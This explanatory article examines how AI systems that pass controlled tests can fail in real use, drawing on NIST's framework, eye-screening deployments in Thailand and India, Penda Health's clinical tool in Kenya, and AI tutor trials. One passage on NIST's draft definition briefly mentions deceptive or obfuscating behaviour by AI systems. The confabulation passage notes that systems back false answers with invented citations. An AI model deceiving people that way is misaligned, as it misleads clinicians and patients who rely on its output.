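# Human-AI configuration risks: how AI systems that pass controlled tests fail in use

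## What a human-AI configuration is and why tests can miss its failures

To test whether a program can summarise hospital records, its developer might give it complete, typed records and ask a specialist to compare each summary with the original. A doctor on a night shift, with four minutes before the next patient, might run the same program on a record that is missing two pages and read the summary instead of the record. The two settings use the same software in different human-AI configurations.

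A human-AI configuration is the division of work between people and an AI system, with the interface, information and setting that connect them. It includes who prepares the system's input, who sees its output and in what form, who may overrule it, and how much time that person has. Developers usually set most of these conditions in advance when they test a system, so it can do well in testing and still cause harm once people use it.

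Configurations range from fully manual, where people do the work unaided, to fully autonomous, where a system decides without them. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), also describes systems between these ends that pass a decision to a human expert or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. The hospital program could sit almost anywhere on this range. A doctor might read the record first and use the summary as a check, or read only the summary, or the hospital might send summaries straight to the next ward without a doctor's review. More autonomy is not always more dangerous. NIST says models that improve video compression, for example, may not need human oversight. The arrangement on paper can also be misleading. If a hospital names the doctor as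 the decision-maker but the doctor approves every summary unread, the program is in effect making the decision.

### Where the term comes from

The 2023 framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, deploy or use AI, and it uses "human-AI configuration" as a neutral term for an arrangement that may be good or bad. NIST adds that the results of human-AI interaction vary. In some perceptual tasks, the AI part can amplify human biases until the joint decisions are more biased than those of the person or the system alone, but a team that takes such effects into account can perform better overall. A companion Playbook suggests actions under each of the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage risk). NIST's *Map*, the part of the Playbook on understanding a system's context, starts from the premise that even highly accurate systems can cause harm. It advises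 organisations to plan for risks related to human-AI configurations and to record who oversees a system after release.

The phrase became the name of a risk in July 2024, when NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* listed human-AI configuration seventh among twelve risks created or worsened by systems that generate text, images and other content. NIST defines it as arrangements or interactions that can lead a person to treat a system inappropriately as human, to become emotionally entangled with it, or to experience algorithm aversion, automation bias or over-reliance. These all happen to the user, so the list leaves out problems such as a weak camera or an overloaded shift, although both belong to the arrangement in the 2023 sense. That wider sense is more useful for explaining failures in use, since the user's state of mind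 may be only part of what went wrong.

The first public draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), released in April 2024, also included mis-specified goals, deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems, and abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by people in its definition of human-AI configuration. The final text moved misuse to a general note on sources of risk and dropped mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour from the definition. NIST limited the final profile to risks with existing empirical evidence, which may explain why deceptive behaviour was dropped. Human-AI configuration is still not fully separate from misuse, since a footnote in the final profile lists it under misuse by humans in one possible grouping of the twelve risks.

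The final definition leaves out some failures that the draft covered. It no longer includes someone using a chatbot to write fraudulent letters, or an employee giving a badly worded goal to an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as editing files or buying goods). Both definitions include a doctor trusting a false summary.

NIST has announced a revision of the 2023 framework. In late August 2026, a notice above the online copy of its *Executive Summary* (2023) still described the revision as in progress, as had a similar notice in June on the overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which bears directly on human-AI configuration. The name may change, however, because NIST is working the term "super intelligence"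 into its communications following an executive order of September 2026. Its programme page of 30 September doesn't mention a new version of the framework.

### Over-reliance, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Three of the terms in the profile's definition describe a mismatch between a person's trust and a system's reliability. Over-reliance means depending on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system, even against other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output because a machine produced it. NIST notes that experts who unnecessarily avoid these systems deprive themselves or others of the benefits.

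NIST treats over-reliance as an example of automation bias, but people can over-rely on a program without that bias. A doctor shows automation bias by believing the program's summary over a contradictory note in the record. Another doctor, who never opens the record because the shift leaves no time, also over-relies on the program but may have no special faith in it. Training that might correct misplaced faith will not give the second doctor time to check.

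Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 summaries are right. A doctor who accepts all 100 accepts 5 errors, while one who distrusts the program and rejects 20 at random will, on average, discard 19 good summaries to avoid 1 bad one. Both would do better if they could tell which summaries to check.

The same screen can produce any of these results. NIST noted in the framework that people interpret outputs and explanations differently according to their preferences, traits and skills. They also differ in what they have seen the system do. A doctor who caught a serious error in the first week may ignore the program for months, while a colleague who has seen two hundred good summaries in a row may stop checking them. The profile links over-reliance to the growing reliability of generative systems, so a user could move from aversion to over-reliance even if the interface never changes.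 Another known risk on NIST's list is selective adherence, in which people follow a machine's advice when it fits what they already believe and disregard it otherwise.

All this makes the problem hard to solve through design. A prominent warning may persuade a trusting user to check the record but may also persuade a sceptical one to abandon the program. Whether a user relies on the system too much also depends on how reliable it is where it is used. If a program scored 95% in the developer's test but scores only 80% on the hospital's own scans, a doctor who bases their trust on the test result will trust the program too much.

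### Four differences between development and use

The most obvious difference between tests and use is in the inputs and equipment, since a system cannot use information that never reaches it. NIST cautions that developers may choose datasets more because they are easy to obtain than because they suit the purpose. Datasets can also become outdated or detached from their original context. In use, the input depends on the scanner, phone or connection people have, and on what they think is worth typing. A test set of complete records does not show how the system behaves when a page is missing.

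Workflow and incentives also differ between tests and workplaces. A reviewer in a test has one task and enough time for it, while a worker has other duties and may have to answer for delays more often than for unchecked errors. NIST wrote in 2023 that researchers still needed to study how far people have the power and the incentive to challenge an AI system's output, and suggested collecting data on how often and why people overrule systems in use. The developer and the organisation that deploys a system may also measure risk differently. For example, a hospital that adopts the vendor's figures may end up using a definition of success that does not fit its own wards.

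Users can be skilled in their own field without understanding the AI system they use. Physicians bring expertise in medicine, as NIST observes, and should not need to become data scientists to use a clinical system. But the people who built the system know what a score of 0.7 means, which inputs the model has rarely processed, and that a fluent sentence may be false. Their users may know none of this, and may assume that an AI system works well in all settings. The profile's discussion of confabulation, the confident production of false content, includes a case much like the hospital program, in which a false summary of patient information leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. Generative systems can also back a wrong answer with invented reasoning or citations, which makes the error look better supported than it is to readers who do not know this can happen.

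Tests can also miss failures that depend on duration and scale. Over months of use, the environment can change until a system no longer meets the assumptions of its design, which NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's part on evaluation, calls drift. Trust grows or erodes over the same months, and an emotional attachment to a chatbot may form long after a test session would have ended. Scale matters mainly because of rare errors. If an error occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 independent cases has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing no example of it, whereas a service with a million uses a day will produce about 100 examples daily. When many organisations rely on the same model, they may also all suffer the same failure at once, a danger that NIST discusses as algorithmic monocultures.

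### Controlled and non-optimised testing

In a controlled test, the developer or researcher fixes the inputs, the equipment, the task and the role of the user. A benchmark is the most controlled kind, with a fixed set of tasks, known answers and no user. If two programs summarise the same patient records under the same conditions, the tester can attribute a clear difference in quality to the programs. Such a test has internal validity, which means that no outside factor distorts the relationship being tested. Testers can also include dangerous cases without putting a patient at risk. But tight control often reduces external validity, the degree to which a result holds beyond the conditions that produced it.

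Non-optimised testing is less controlled: ordinary users work with their own inputs and equipment, in conditions that nobody has arranged to help the system succeed. The term adapts a phrase from the Playbook, in which NIST advises organisations to test systems regularly in "non-optimized conditions". In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, whereas a non-optimised test of the hospital program could simply have a busy doctor use it. When such a test goes badly, the tester may struggle to tell whether the scan, the summary or the doctor's hurry caused the failure. A controlled test of each part can help to locate the fault, provided that someone has first noticed that the whole arrangement fails.

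### A model of the steps to a good outcome

A simple model shows how much a test of the system alone can leave out. Suppose that a good outcome requires a usable input (U), a correct output (C), a user who understands that output (K) and a user who acts on it appropriately (A). The probability that all four occur is

P(U) × P(C | U) × P(K | U, C) × P(A | U, C, K)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first counts only the cases that got through the earlier steps.

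Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 80%, or 800, have usable records. The program summarises 95% of those records correctly, which leaves 760. Doctors understand 80% of the correct summaries, or 608, and act appropriately on 80% of those, or about 486.

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.49

So a system that is 95% accurate yields a good outcome about half the time. The developer's benchmark score would still be 95%, because a benchmark with clean records measures only the second factor. A flawless program would raise the rate of good outcomes only from 49% to 51%, whereas better scanning that made 95% of records usable would raise it to 58% with no change to the program. Oxford researchers studied a real chain of this kind in a trial where members of the public used chatbots to judge medical symptoms.

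The multiplication is valid only if the figures come from the same cases. A developer cannot multiply 80% from a usability study in a quiet office by 80% from a busy ward's scanning log, because a staff shortage may well affect scanning, reading and treatment at once.

Most importantly, the model leaves out users who catch the system's errors. It counts every wrong summary as a failure, yet a doctor who notices an implausible dose and goes back to the record can still treat the patient properly. In the example, the program gets 40 of the 800 usable records wrong. If doctors caught and corrected half of those errors, 20 more patients would have a good outcome, and the total would rise to about 506. Catching bad inputs could help far more patients. If the program flagged the 200 unusable records and doctors found the missing information some other way, many of those patients might do well too.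 The 0.49 therefore covers only the good outcomes that need no such correction, and the overall probability may be higher. How much higher depends on whether doctors check the program's work or over-rely on it.

The model also counts all failures equally, although an unread summary may waste a few minutes while a wrong one may lead to a death. It leaves out changes over time, such as a doctor trusting the hundredth summary more or less than the first. It suits a single decision better than a long conversation, where there may be no one correct output, or an AI agent that acts before any user has read anything. It also does not compare the results with the same work done without AI. A good outcome for half the patients could be a poor result or a large improvement, depending on how doctors do with the records alone. NIST notes that such a baseline is hard to establish systematically because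 AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

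## Eye screening in Thai clinics: an accurate model meets poor images and slow connections

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand shows how much can depend on the first step in that model, a usable input. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The disease can cause blindness, but early treatment can save a patient's sight, so health services try to photograph the retinas of people with diabetes before they notice a problem. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had too few doctors to read all the photographs. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients.

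### Screening before and after the system

Under the old process, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes during a check-up and made a first assessment. In interviews for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that most nurses could recognise an abnormal eye but not judge how severe the disease was. An ophthalmologist, usually working elsewhere, therefore decided whether the patient needed an examination in person. Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got answers one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying photographs by instant message and heard back within days, or occasionally hours. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review.

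With Google's system, the nurse still took the photograph and then uploaded it to remote computers, where the model graded it and recommended for or against a referral. In principle this took less than ten minutes, so patients could hear the result before they went home. Some nurses hoped to learn from the system's readings. One told Beede and colleagues that doctors "don't believe us," and several wanted evidence to show to doctors who dismissed their assessments.

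The model had done very well on Thai photographs before the fieldwork was published. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. The model caught 97% of the cases serious enough for a referral (its sensitivity), while the human graders caught 74%. It correctly cleared 96% of the cases without such disease (its specificity), slightly fewer than the graders' 98%.

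The comparison used the right country and the right kind of patient, but all 25,326 images were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge. It therefore could not show what would happen to a patient whose picture was too dark to read.

### What happened in the clinics

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work. Alongside the fieldwork, a separate study measured the system's accuracy with patients who had agreed to close observation and medical supervision. Such fieldwork can explain why a clinic falls behind or nurses become frustrated, but it cannot show whether more patients kept their sight.

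MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some of their pictures were blurred or had dark areas.

When the system rejected an image, the clinic told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses resented these referrals when they believed the eye was healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing the photograph to get it accepted. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that other nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time, cost and travel an on-the-spot referral might involve. Accuracy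 figures would not include patients who stayed away for this reason.

Slow internet connections caused delays even when the photographs were good. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours, in a programme where nurses could photograph dozens. Some clinics had to reschedule appointments. A model that needs a few minutes to produce a result can slow a clinic that used to photograph everyone in the morning and email the pictures later.

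The system did help when the photograph and the connection were good enough. Nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. One nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. Beede told MIT Technology Review that patients didn't much mind whether a person or a machine read their images and cared more about what the visit would be like.

### Why refusing poor images is a trade-off

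Google had a good reason to refuse poor images. A dark patch can hide the damage the model is meant to detect, and a patient who gets a false all-clear has no reason to see a specialist. Referring a patient whose image is poor is safer, if the patient goes. But refusing difficult images also protects the accuracy figures, because an ungraded image cannot count as a wrong answer. Refusals burden the nurse who has to retake the picture and the patient who has to travel.

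Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. A strict system refuses a fifth of the photographs, equally often for ill and healthy people, and catches 97% of the disease in the rest, which is its reported sensitivity. It identifies only about 78 of the 100 ill people at the screening (100 × 0.80 × 0.97). Another 20 are among the 200 people whose photographs it refused. The clinic refers all 200, although 180 of them don't have the disease.

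Suppose that a more lenient system accepts every photograph and detects 90% of cases. Its reported sensitivity is lower, but it identifies 12 more ill people on the day and saves a trip for the 180 healthy people whose photographs the strict system refused. It also gives a false all-clear to 10 ill people, compared with only 2 or 3 under the strict system.

The number of ill people each system gets to a specialist depends on which patients make the trip. In this example, the strict system does better if people whose photographs were refused attend at more than about 62% of the rate of people told they have signs of disease. That seems likely if the specialist works in the same building, and less likely if the trip costs a day's wages. To choose well, a clinic would need to know its own attendance rates, which an accuracy test on accepted images can't measure.

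### Repairs and the later Thai study

The researchers changed the study's rules to avoid some of the unnecessary trips. Clinics had automatically referred patients whose images were refused, but under the new rules eye specialists first reviewed each refused image alongside the patient's medical records. Beede explains that this helped ensure a referral was necessary. The reviews took specialists' time, which was scarce in Thailand, but only for the refused images.

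Google's team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images better. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a competing system, told MIT Technology Review that AI should fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty rather than simply reject it. In 2023, Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* listed changes to patient education and scheduling among the adjustments that followed the introduction of AI, but neither these changes nor the other proposals would speed up slow uploads.

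*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the main accuracy results from Thai clinics. The researchers screened patients between December 2018 and March 2020, apparently alongside the fieldwork and not after the system was repaired. They followed 7,651 eligible patients at nine primary care sites, and retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. For disease that threatened a patient's vision, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for those specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The model therefore still recognised disease well outside the laboratory.

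The study gives less detail on the burden on patients. The clinics referred 2,412 people, or 31.5%, but this total combines referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), poor eyesight and ungradable images. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 trade review in Retinal Physician, puts the share of images refused in the Thai study at 8% to 39%. If that range reflects differences between clinics, the same model was far more useful in some than in others. The researchers also excluded people when nobody could photograph either eye.

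In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the system's benefits for care delivery "implied but unproven". These benefits included better attendance after a referral and less work for human graders. They added that slow internet and camera problems still had no validated solutions, and that patients might not be able to get specialist care even if screening worked perfectly.

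### Results from larger deployments

The best evidence on Google's system at scale comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 images, one per patient, from 45 sites. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, but they compared the system's grades with the agreed judgement of three ophthalmologists per image. On gradable images, the system caught 97.0% of severe or more advanced retinopathy, with a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the remaining severe or more advanced cases as moderate, so those patients still qualified for a referral.

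The system still refused many images. It classed 20.9% (947) as ungradable for retinopathy, close to the share reported from the Thai clinics years earlier. The ophthalmologists classed only 13.1% (596) as ungradable, so they could read at least 351 of the images that the system refused. The system also refused more images than it graded as showing moderate or worse retinopathy (674). Patients, cameras and clinics differed between the two countries, so the model may have improved even though the percentages are similar.

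They also don't show exactly how many patients had to travel. The Indian sites took up to three photographs of each eye and, if none was usable, gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, so some eyes that failed at first may have been graded in the end. But one ungradable eye was enough for a referral, so the share of patients referred could be higher than the share of eyes that were ungradable.

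The system refused 32.5% of images from people over 60 but only 14.9% of those from younger people. Brant and colleagues suspect that clouding in the eye and pupils that don't widen fully explain the difference, although they could not measure the causes. If they are right, better lighting would solve only part of the problem. They set the quality threshold to favour accurate diagnosis, and they say that each institution could in principle adjust it. Someone therefore still has to make the trade-off seen in the Thai clinics, between accurate diagnosis and refusing fewer images.

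A system that accepts nearly every image can fail in the opposite way. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested three other companies' systems in northern India and installed the best performer in a community health centre in Punjab. They had clearly planned for the problems seen in Thailand. Staff photographed patients' eyes in a room with sealed windows, after the patients had spent at least two minutes in the dark to let their pupils widen. The team also improved the internet connection after a two-week trial.

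The chosen system accepted photographs of 99.5% of the 686 eyes, although human graders found 7.3% of the eyes ungradable, often because of cataracts. Some patients may therefore have received results that their photographs could not support. The system caught 79% of the cases that needed a referral, but only about a quarter of those with macular oedema.

Poor photographs can also lower a system's accuracy when it does accept them. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) covers a product developed with hospital images of widened pupils, taken with fixed cameras. When field workers in India went house to house with handheld cameras and did not widen the pupils, the system caught only about 63% of the cases that needed referral.

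There is now good evidence that fast results can help patients reach a specialist. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and a Tanzanian medical centre ran a trial with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that, among those who needed a referral, 35.9% of people screened with AI support attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those who had standard screening. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, pooled six studies from the United States and Rwanda and also found higher attendance with AI. They think the instant results are the most likely reason. But their review gives no separate result for patients with ungradable images, so it can't show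 whether those patients benefited too.

Even in the Tanzanian trial, almost two-thirds of the people who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues found that only 9 of 64 referred patients followed the advice, and 5 of those 9 went to facilities without eye services. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* reports that in 2024 the company began licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand, which aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report that by March 2026 the model had supported more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. Two minutes is much shorter than ten weeks, but it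 is the best case, and the announcement gives neither a typical waiting time nor a refusal rate. Without those figures for Thailand, we cannot tell whether its clinics have overcome the problems of 2020, though the Indian results suggest that refused images, at least, remain common.

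## Clinical advice in Kenya and AI tutors: how the rollout changes the result

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that checks clinicians' decisions against the patient's record. Its serious warnings were mostly sound, but clinicians often carried on without resolving them. In the Thai clinics, by contrast, the trouble often began earlier, with a photograph the model couldn't read. After Penda repaired the software and coached its staff, many more of the warnings led to a change.

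Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers deal with everything from infant fevers to heart disease. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o to look for mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda designed the tool and tested it with OpenAI.

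### How AI Consult works

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to ask for advice by clicking a button in the electronic record and choosing what they wanted feedback on. Penda's own reviewers scored 85 of 100 sampled responses at 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice.

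The January 2025 version runs automatically while the clinician fills in the record as usual. Whenever they leave one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the software sends the model everything documented so far, along with a summary of clinical guidelines, details of what Penda's clinics can offer, and examples of problems of different severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

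Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem. Only red interrupts the clinician, with a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing. They can acknowledge it without changing anything, but if they change the entry, the software checks it again.

Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. She says that on any other day she would have missed the telltale whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

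Penda had to experiment to find the right time to give the advice. It first considered running the check only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Without the green check mark, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many warnings, especially unhelpful ones, start to ignore them, including the ones that matter. This alert fatigue leads users to dismiss good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias, where they accept bad advice.

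Suppose 10 of every 100 visits contain a serious error. A sensitive tool warns about 9 of them but also interrupts 45 visits where nothing is wrong, so only one warning in six is right. A stricter tool catches 7 errors and interrupts 7 visits where nothing is wrong. If clinicians read all the stricter tool's warnings but only half of the sensitive tool's, they will see 7 real errors with the stricter tool and 4 or 5 with the sensitive one. The sensitive tool would then prevent fewer errors, even though it detects more.

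During testing at Penda, red warnings appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered the requests for more detail reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too big a change in how the clinics took notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept red for missing vital signs, which clinicians need to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Engineers also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red warning triggered a check of the section the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red warning and repeat the cycle.

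An expert who scores warnings one at a time can easily miss this problem, because they give each warning their full attention, while a clinician sees the same warning as one of many in a shift.

### The 2025 study

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. For the clinicians without the new version, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the warnings it would have given but not displaying them.

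To measure errors, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reported figures imply roughly 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with the tool and 35 without it, and roughly 49 treatment errors per 100 visits with the tool and 57 without it.

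Patients did not clearly fare better. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered, and their answers may be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients whom the reviewers thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

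OpenAI had a large stake in the result. It supplied the model, paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who reviewed the records. Several researchers worked for OpenAI and others for Penda. Random assignment and blind review reduce the potential for bias, but the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Two reviewers reading the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

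The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The gap was widest in visits with many checks. A busier clinic might not be able to spare the extra minutes.

### What changed after the first month

Penda treated February as an induction period. It trained clinicians at the start and collected their feedback, but did not yet coach them to act on the warnings. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with at least one red warning unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Once Penda had improved the software and begun coaching, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

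Some of the causes were technical. Penda's staff watched clinicians at every clinic and found that responses had become slow because many people were using the tool at once. Testing before the launch had not revealed this. Engineers brought the average response time down to under three seconds. Red warnings were also not always visible in the early weeks. Penda rewrote the model's instructions so that it no longer recommended tests the clinics didn't have.

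The other changes concerned the staff. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached people one to one. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a clinician had improved a patient's care by acting on a red warning. Penda told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Some had been writing up visits after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit, when the tool's advice could still affect the patient's care.

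The effect on errors grew as well. In the induction period, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than the comparison group, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the main period, the reductions were 16% and 13%, though the margins of error for the two periods overlap. The effect on errors in ordering tests was, if anything, slightly smaller in the main period.

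This is good evidence that the same model can be more or less useful depending on how an organisation introduces it. The comparison group makes it unlikely that a change in patients or seasons explains the drop in unresolved warnings. But Penda changed the speed, the display, the thresholds and the coaching within a few weeks, and clinicians were gaining practice throughout, so the study can't show how much the coaching alone contributed.

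The measure that Penda used for its coaching also has a weakness, because a clinician can clear a red warning by writing a fuller note without giving better care. Reviewers did find treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended in green. For tests, the error rates were nearly the same, at 29% of red visits and 31% of green ones. Despite the coaching, the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end.

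Patients may be harmed when a clinician misses or ignores a warning. During the induction period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red warnings to give oxygen and recheck the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software recorded red warnings in shadow mode, where no clinician could see them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

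### The later randomised trial

A second study at Penda, which focused on patients' health, began four days after the first one ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Some of the researchers worked for Penda.

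The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement.

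Clinicians with the tool kept better records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, an independent panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to rate these clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may be avoidable.

The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573 and rejected it in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial, and clinicians were free to ignore it.

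The two studies don't show that more coaching would have produced healthier patients. The earlier one found no significant difference in how patients felt, even with the coaching. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which leaves little room for any tool to reduce failures. The clinicians in the comparison group may also have been unusually good. As the weeks went on in the first study, clinicians made fewer mistakes before any warning appeared, and some of those who had learned from the tool may have ended up in the trial's comparison group.

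### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities that offer students an AI tutor face a similar problem, because the tutor can only help those who use it well. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

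That gain was in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the use of the tutor. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that coaches pupils through problems. Google and its partner, Fab AI, asked their teachers to use it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. Uptake was 69%, more than Google had expected. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but Google was testing its own product, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gain would last.

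Pupils in Tennessee had time to use an AI tutor but mostly chose not to. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in the daily remedial mathematics sessions that struggling pupils already attended. The platform came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that offers hints and questions but not answers. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and software, without an AI tutor.

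Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue is that most students don't use Khanmigo as a good tutor.

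In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, emphasises a larger estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for a pupil who takes part actively for a full year. That figure still describes the practice platform and the tutor together. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't show what the tutor added. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, and it later redesigned the platform to start the tutor automatically during practice.

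Grades fell at the University of Maryland when students had access to an AI tutor. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that 15 of the instructors, chosen at random, added the university's AI assistant to their classes. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and used course materials that the instructor selected. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to it, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes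 and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced other ways of learning. Almost three-quarters of the requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. The assistant had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default it gave the answer directly.

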